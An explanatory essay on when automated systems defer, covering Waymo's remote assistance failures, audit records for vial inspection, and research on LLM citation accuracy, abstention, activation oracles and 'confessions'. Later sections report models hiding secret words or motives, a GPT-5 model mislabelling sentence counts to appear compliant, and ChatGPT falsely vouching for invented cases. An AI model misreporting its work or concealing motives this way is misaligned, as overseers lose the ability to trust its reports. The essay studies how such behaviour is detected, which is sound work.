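A better policy would take the queue into account, since cars wait longer for a review when reviewers are busy. Suppose a car is 99.9% sure that it can cross safely, a crash counts as a loss of 10,000, and each minute standing in the intersection counts as a loss of 10. Crossing without help has an expected loss of 10. Asking an agent who never makes a mistake has a loss of 5 if the answer takes 30 seconds, so the car should ask. If the car first has to wait 4.3 minutes for an agent, the loss from asking rises to 48, and the car should cross without help. The car's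 confidence is the same in both cases, so a fixed confidence threshold would lead to the wrong choice in one of them.

Stopping is a good default for one uncertain car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping together can block the roads that ambulances need.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so other drivers had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened from video. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.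 It did not hit anyone.

Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. Until the agent replied, the Waymo had behaved better than the drivers around it.

Asking for help made the outcome worse here, but one case doesn't show that asking is a bad policy. The human agents may correct many more mistakes than they cause. To find out, Waymo would have to count how often an agent's answer turned a wrong action into a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

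A wrong "Yes" would have made the car wait a little longer than needed, whereas the agent's wrong "No" could have led to a child's death. The software could accept a "Yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm a "No". If an agent wrongly says "No" about one active bus in 200, two independent agents would both do so for one in 40,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures. The second check would also take agents' time, which ran short in San Francisco.

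Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is also doubtful for a more general reason, which is that a car asks for help when its evidence is unclear but can reject an answer only if it has evidence against that answer. The ability to reject advice is therefore least useful on the questions the car asks. That ability may still prevent a collision, since the car can detect a child in its path even when it can't tell whether a bus's signals are on.

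The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driver's license or saw outdated pictures. A missing license seems unlikely, since the agent worked in Michigan and the licensing concern is about agents abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the error either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved. Automation bias also seems an unlikely cause, because the reported question did not suggest an answer.

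Waymo had already dealt with a different problem around school buses. It told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that some of its cars had stopped for buses and then moved off too early because the software classified the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin.

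That correction could not have prevented an agent's mistake, and it may not have solved the original problem either. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

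Austin's schools had suggested a simpler policy, that Waymo stop driving while children were being picked up or dropped off. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it would do so. The policy would reduce service, but it wouldn't depend on a car recognizing a bus or an agent answering correctly.

### Hazards that a car does not recognize

Remote assistance can help only if the car detects a problem. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101, a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's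 freeways on November 11.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

This was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after its cars entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times, and resumed them later in the year. According to an NHTSA notice about the earlier problem, the software could let a car enter such a zone and continue at speed. The planned remedy was to make the software detect construction zones. This suggests that the cars often did not recognize the closures, so they would have had no reason to ask about them.

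Asking for help is also less useful on a freeway. A car traveling at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so it may reach the hazard before an agent replies. Stopping in the lane to wait could cause a crash. A driverless car therefore has to either handle more situations alone on a freeway than it would on a city street or stay off freeways.

California chose the second option, which amounts to making the cars abstain on a whole class of roads. Before it lifts the restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

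### What Waymo changed

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the San Francisco hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. Cars that reach dark traffic lights then don't need to contact an agent.

Sending one message to all the cars addresses the cause of the backlog, because hundreds of cars send nearly the same question in a blackout and one message can replace hundreds of separate answers. However, a wrong message could misdirect hundreds of cars at once. Dropping the individual checks also adds risk if agents sometimes stopped cars from making unsafe crossings. The size of that risk depends on how often they did so, and Waymo has not published that figure.

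Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

New California rules from April 2026 set standards for remote staff. They also let emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A company would struggle to comply if its cars were all waiting for a remote agent, so the rule gives companies a reason to prepare for a surge in requests for help.

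Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, and his co-authors argued that regulators should find out before an emergency whether robotaxi companies can meet their obligations, according to Smart Cities Dive. A company could run a rehearsal like the vial factory's test with cracked vials. It could send its agents as many requests as a blackout would produce and mix in recordings of school buses whose signals were known to be on. The test would measure how long the agents took and whether they made more mistakes when busy.

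### How do these failures compare with the crash record?

None of the failures described here caused a reported crash, and Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. That rate is 82% lower, which amounts to about 841 fewer injury crashes. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

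An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive.

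These figures measure the cars and their remote agents together, so they can't show how well either would do alone. They also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as a delayed ambulance. Averages can hide a rare bad day, because at the fleet's February 2026 rate, 1,000 cars drive about 190,000 miles a day, less than 0.1% of Waymo's total miles.

By Waymo's estimates for San Francisco, taking the cars off city streets would lead to about one more injury crash a day if average human drivers drove those 190,000 miles instead. By that measure, suspending the service for an evening to clear the roads for ambulances is easy to justify, but suspending it for months would need a much stronger reason. These estimates can't settle the freeway dispute, because Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

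## How can people question a system about what it knows?

Investigators know that a Waymo agent in Michigan answered "No" to a car's query about a school bus's signals, but they have not determined why. A reviewer has the same problem whenever a system records only its answer. They need to know what the answer was based on, what evidence was missing, what would change the answer, and whether the system had encountered similar cases before. This information matters for accepted cases too, because someone may have to explain months later why the factory released a cracked vial.

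### A record for one held vial

The table shows a record for a vial in the holding tray. The details are invented, but the thresholds are those for an inspector who can check six vials a minute.

| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Held the vial for the inspector. Probability of a defect: 0.006. Policy version 12 releases vials below 0.0016 and scraps them above 0.0096. |
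| What does the answer rest on? | One photograph from camera 2, with a dark line 3 mm below the stopper. Model version 3.1. |
| What is missing? | A view from the side. Glare hides part of the line. |
| What would change it? | A clear scan would lower the probability to 0.0007, and the factory would release the vial. A flag would raise it to 0.05, and the factory would scrap it. |
| Has the system met such cases before? | Under the old lamp, 1,500 similar vials, 9 of them cracked. Under the new lamp, 20 similar vials, none cracked. |

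The scanner flags 90% of defective vials and 10% of sound ones. If its mistakes are independent of the camera's, one scan would be enough to decide this case, whether or not it flags the vial.

The last row should worry the inspector most, because its estimate of 0.006 matches the old record of 9 cracks in 1,500 vials, but this photograph was taken under the new lamp. Twenty vials without a crack are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. If the rate were 5%, the factory should scrap the vial without a scan.

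The software, not a language model, wrote these entries. It logged the photograph and the version numbers, calculated the effect of a scan, searched a database for similar vials, and found the missing view by comparing the photographs against a fixed list. Another person can therefore check every entry.

### Rules, databases and heat maps

Early expert systems were easy to question because their knowledge consisted of explicit rules. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built one called MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. One of its roughly 500 rules was that if bacteria are round, grow in chains and take up a dye called Gram's stain, there is fairly strong evidence that they are streptococci.

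The MYCIN program worked backward from a possible conclusion to the facts it needed, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. When prompted for how the bacteria grew, for example, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's result. The HOW command listed the rules and facts that had led to a conclusion.

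These answers were exact because the program displayed the rules it ran on, but they did not show why a rule was true. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug can discolor growing teeth, but William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, pointed out in 1983 that the program did not contain this reason. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection would need it to decide whether to make an exception. Explicit rules are also impractical for many tasks. For example, nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognizing a crack in a photograph.

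A database can record the provenance of each fact, meaning where and how it was obtained. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links, for example from a vial to its batch and from the batch to its glass supplier. A reviewer can follow the links from a decision back to the facts behind it. Searching from a fact to the decisions that relied on it can be even more useful. If engineers learn on Friday that camera 2 has been out of focus since Tuesday, one query can list every vial that the system released using that camera's photographs from those days.

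A recorded fact can be false even if its provenance is good. A missing entry is ambiguous. If the database lists no faults for a camera, either someone checked it and found none or nobody checked. The factory should therefore record checks as well as faults.

Neither approach explains what happens inside the camera's model, which has no readable rules. *Feature attribution* estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The draft Annex 22 would have manufacturers use it when they test critical models. One version covers a small patch of the photograph at a time and measures how much the model's estimated probability of a defect changes. If covering the dark line lowers the estimate from 0.006 to 0.0004, and covering anything else makes little difference, the estimate depends mainly on the line.

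A heat map of these effects can reveal that a model is reacting to glare. But it shows only where the model found its evidence, so it might look the same whether the model classified the line as a crack or a scratch. Some maps don't show even the location reliably. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, certain popular methods still produced nearly the same map.

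### How often do citations support the claim?

A language model can search a collection of documents and cite a source for each claim. The reader can then see which evidence the answer is based on, provided that each source exists and supports the claim.

The links that AI systems cite now usually work, but the cited pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

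The test is strict. It counts a claim as unsupported if the evaluator is uncertain, and it treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. A model that cites once per paragraph may therefore look worse than one that cites every sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes higher figures from another benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On a third benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Figures from different tests are hard to compare, but readers of a high-stakes report should open the sources.

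Citation accuracy also leaves out sources that a system failed to cite. *DeepTRACE* (2025) therefore uses two measures:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct citations}}{\text{all citations}}\qquad\text{thoroughness}=\frac{\text{correct citations}}{\text{all correct citations possible}}$$

In one worked example, an answer contains seven citations, of which four are correct, so its accuracy is 57%. It could have contained ten correct citations, so its thoroughness is 40%. Neither measure counts sources that contradict a claim, although a reviewer would most want to know about those.

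Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and mistakes can enter at each handover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced these mistakes through three systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages copied from single documents had lost necessary context. When an agent summarized all the results of a search together, 62% of its sentences contained a mistake. The agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of the errors it introduced were hallucinations. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, and many of the claims with citation errors may still have been true.

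The researchers then gave that agent the original passages instead of another agent's notes and told it not to use uncited information. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%. These figures come from 20 research tasks, and the automatic evaluator's judgments exactly matched people's on only 76% of the sentences those people checked. Still, a factory or laboratory would be wise to store the original passage beside any summary of it.

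*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an evaluation of three legal research tools that gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. These citations can take longer to detect than invented ones, because a lawyer can quickly discover that a case does not exist but has to read a real one to find that it does not support the claim.

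Asking a model to check its own answer is a poor way to verify it. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. It answered that they were, although it had invented them, and the court penalized the lawyers.

### What users did with AVA

AVA is a research assistant for people who work on public policy and economic development. It answers from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports, and each citation opens the relevant page with the passage highlighted. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied its use by more than 2,200 people in 116 countries.

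Before AVA shows an answer, a separate model compares each claim with the retrieved passages and calculates two scores. One is the share of claims that the documents directly support, and the other measures how well independent sources agree. If either score falls below a "high confidence" threshold, or the evidence is too thin or contradictory, AVA abstains, explains what is missing and suggests another question. The paper does not give a number for the threshold.

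When the library held about 50 reports, AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of questions. After the team expanded the library in July 2025, the rate stayed below 10% with the same threshold. A high abstention rate may therefore mean that a system needs more documents rather than a lower threshold.

The team also gave AVA and two commercial tools the same 300 documents and 92 questions, including a request for a pizza recipe. AVA declined 11 questions, including all those unrelated to the documents. Perplexity, with its web search turned off, declined none and wrote a recipe with invented citations to World Bank documents. AVA's developers ran this comparison themselves. Also, how often a tool declined does not show how many of its remaining answers were right.

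Some of the 20 users interviewed took AVA's abstentions as a sign of honesty or of a gap in the research. One kept rewording questions until AVA answered, which could let an unsupported answer through. Another said they would turn to Google if AVA kept abstaining.

Seventeen of the 20 users rated the citations 5 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other three gave them 4. They mostly checked citations for surprising claims or numbers, and reported no mismatches. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it would miss an error that matched what the user expected.

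In a survey of 118 users, 82% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. But when the researchers compared people randomly given access with people on a waiting list, they found no significant difference in how much time AI saved them. Most people on the waiting list were using other AI tools, so AVA may still have saved time compared with working without AI. People who returned to AVA reported saving 1.8 to 3.3 hours a week more than those who used it once, but the difference was only weakly significant, and AVA may not have caused it because people chose whether to return.

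### Deferral as a recorded decision

AVA's threshold is built into the system, so a reviewer cannot easily see how a different threshold would have changed an answer. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) separates the model from the policy that acts on its output. The model assigns probabilities to YES, NO and TBD (insufficient evidence). It learns TBD from labeled examples. For instance, a report that a manager approved one new project is insufficient evidence that the manager approved all new projects.

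A separate, numbered policy then sets the probability needed for each action and sends everything else to TBD. Each decision record contains the input's identifier, the model version, the three probabilities, the threshold and the final action. A reviewer can recalculate old decisions under a new threshold without retraining the model. For example, a vial factory could use these records to see which of last month's vials it would have released under version 13 of its policy.

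The table is calculated from the published test results, before any extra threshold.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| All test cases | 44,597 |
| Cases that should have been TBD | 14,064 |
| Cases the model marked TBD | 14,070 |
| Cases that should have been TBD but got YES or NO | 2,872 |
| Cases with a right answer of YES or NO that got TBD | 2,878 |

The model deferred almost exactly the right number of cases, but about a fifth of those were cases it should not have deferred. A manager who monitored only the deferral rate would have seen no problem. The model decided 68% of the cases itself and got 16% of those wrong, an error rate far too high for high-stakes decisions unless the threshold is made stricter.

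Chandrasekaran, who works for the company Simple Machine Mind, acknowledges several limits. The test mostly used short sentence pairs from public language datasets, so any new field would need its own validation and thresholds. The model reads only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The test also didn't compare it with a separately trained yes-or-no model that abstains when its confidence is low, so the results show that a model can learn to defer, but not that this works better than Chow's rule.

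The record also lacks a reason for each deferral. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt note that a language model may abstain because it lacks the knowledge to answer, because safety training taught it to withhold the answer, or because a filter removed the answer. A reviewer should handle each case differently, and so needs to know the reason.

### Questioning a model's internal states

Even a complete log of probabilities does not show how a model reached them. Anthropic's researchers traced a model's features in detail and found an internal default for not answering, but this kind of tracing takes expert work. Newer methods let people ask about a model's internal states in ordinary language.

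A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. An *activation oracle* is a second language model that takes these numbers as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, such as questions about the instructions a model had received. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states.

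An oracle can invent its answers, like any language model. It can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and guess from that, in which case a reviewer would learn as much by reading the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced invented details through better training, but they were still frequent. Abstaining when the oracle's replies disagreed worked much better. On their version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions.

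Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so the text has to contain information about the original.

Anthropic tested this method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it. Most attempts still failed, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that a model is safe. The method's descriptions can also be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original text. False claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than false quotations, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.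 The method is also too resource-intensive to use on every decision.

### Can a model report its own shortcuts?

A simpler approach is to have the model write a second output about its first one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that does this. In the "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer.

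In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke such behavior, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

Most of the cases in which a model failed to confess involved unclear instructions or mistakes that the model had not detected. This limits how much confessions can help in deciding when to defer, because a model that is confidently wrong has no shortcut to report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a confession may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, while a model's written reasoning sometimes does. Confessions would therefore be unlikely to help in a case like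 that of the Michigan drug company, whose AI agent never told it that process validation was required.

Without special training, models' descriptions of themselves can be very unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave in a described situation and how they did behave. The models understated their harmful behavior. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that models can also overstate their faults. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% or fewer. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

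A reviewer will probably learn more by asking a model about one answer than about its general habits. The reviewer can use the reply to decide where to look, but should check the reply against the logs.

### Do explanations improve reliance or only raise trust?

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt distinguish three ways people defer to an AI system. In *uninformed* deference, people accept an output because it is easiest. In *informed* deference, they can interpret reliable signals that justify accepting it. In *misinformed* deference, misleading signals make an unjustified decision look justified.

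An inspector who approves every vial without looking is uninformed, and more time or better supervision might help. A second inspector studies the held vial's record and relies on 1,500 earlier cases, but is misinformed because nobody recorded the change of lamp. More careful reading would not help the second inspector, so the factory has to correct the record.

Explanations can lead people to defer to wrong outputs by making those outputs more convincing. Jabbour's group tested this in a study published in 2023, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanatory heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the disease, which should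 have warned the clinicians, but the 2.2-point improvement with the biased model could be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that explanations are most useful when they give people an easy way to find errors. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers when people solved mazes, if checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. For the held vial, "a scan would settle this" gives people an easier way to find an error than a heat map does.

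A factory can use vials of known quality to test whether explanations improve inspectors' reliance on the camera or mainly raise their trust in it. Suppose that inspectors without explanations accept 90% of the camera's correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 96% and 55%, they have mainly raised trust. If inspectors still accept 90% of the correct verdicts but only 20% of the wrong ones, the explanations have improved reliance. Inspectors could give the explanations the same high rating for helpfulness in both cases.

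### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a medicine with a shelf life of two years, since a complaint about a vial could arrive after the logs are deleted.

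Article 13 requires instructions that help the organization using a system interpret its output. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The last requirement means designers have to choose a safe default action in advance.

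Together, these articles cover much of what a decision rests on and how well the system performs in general. They do not specifically require a record of what evidence was missing from an individual case or what would have changed the decision. A company could therefore comply and still leave a reviewer unable to answer two of the four questions about a held case.

Under the original law, these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026, to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027, to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. A camera that inspects vials probably falls into neither group, so the factory's duty to keep such records would come mainly from drug-manufacturing rules.
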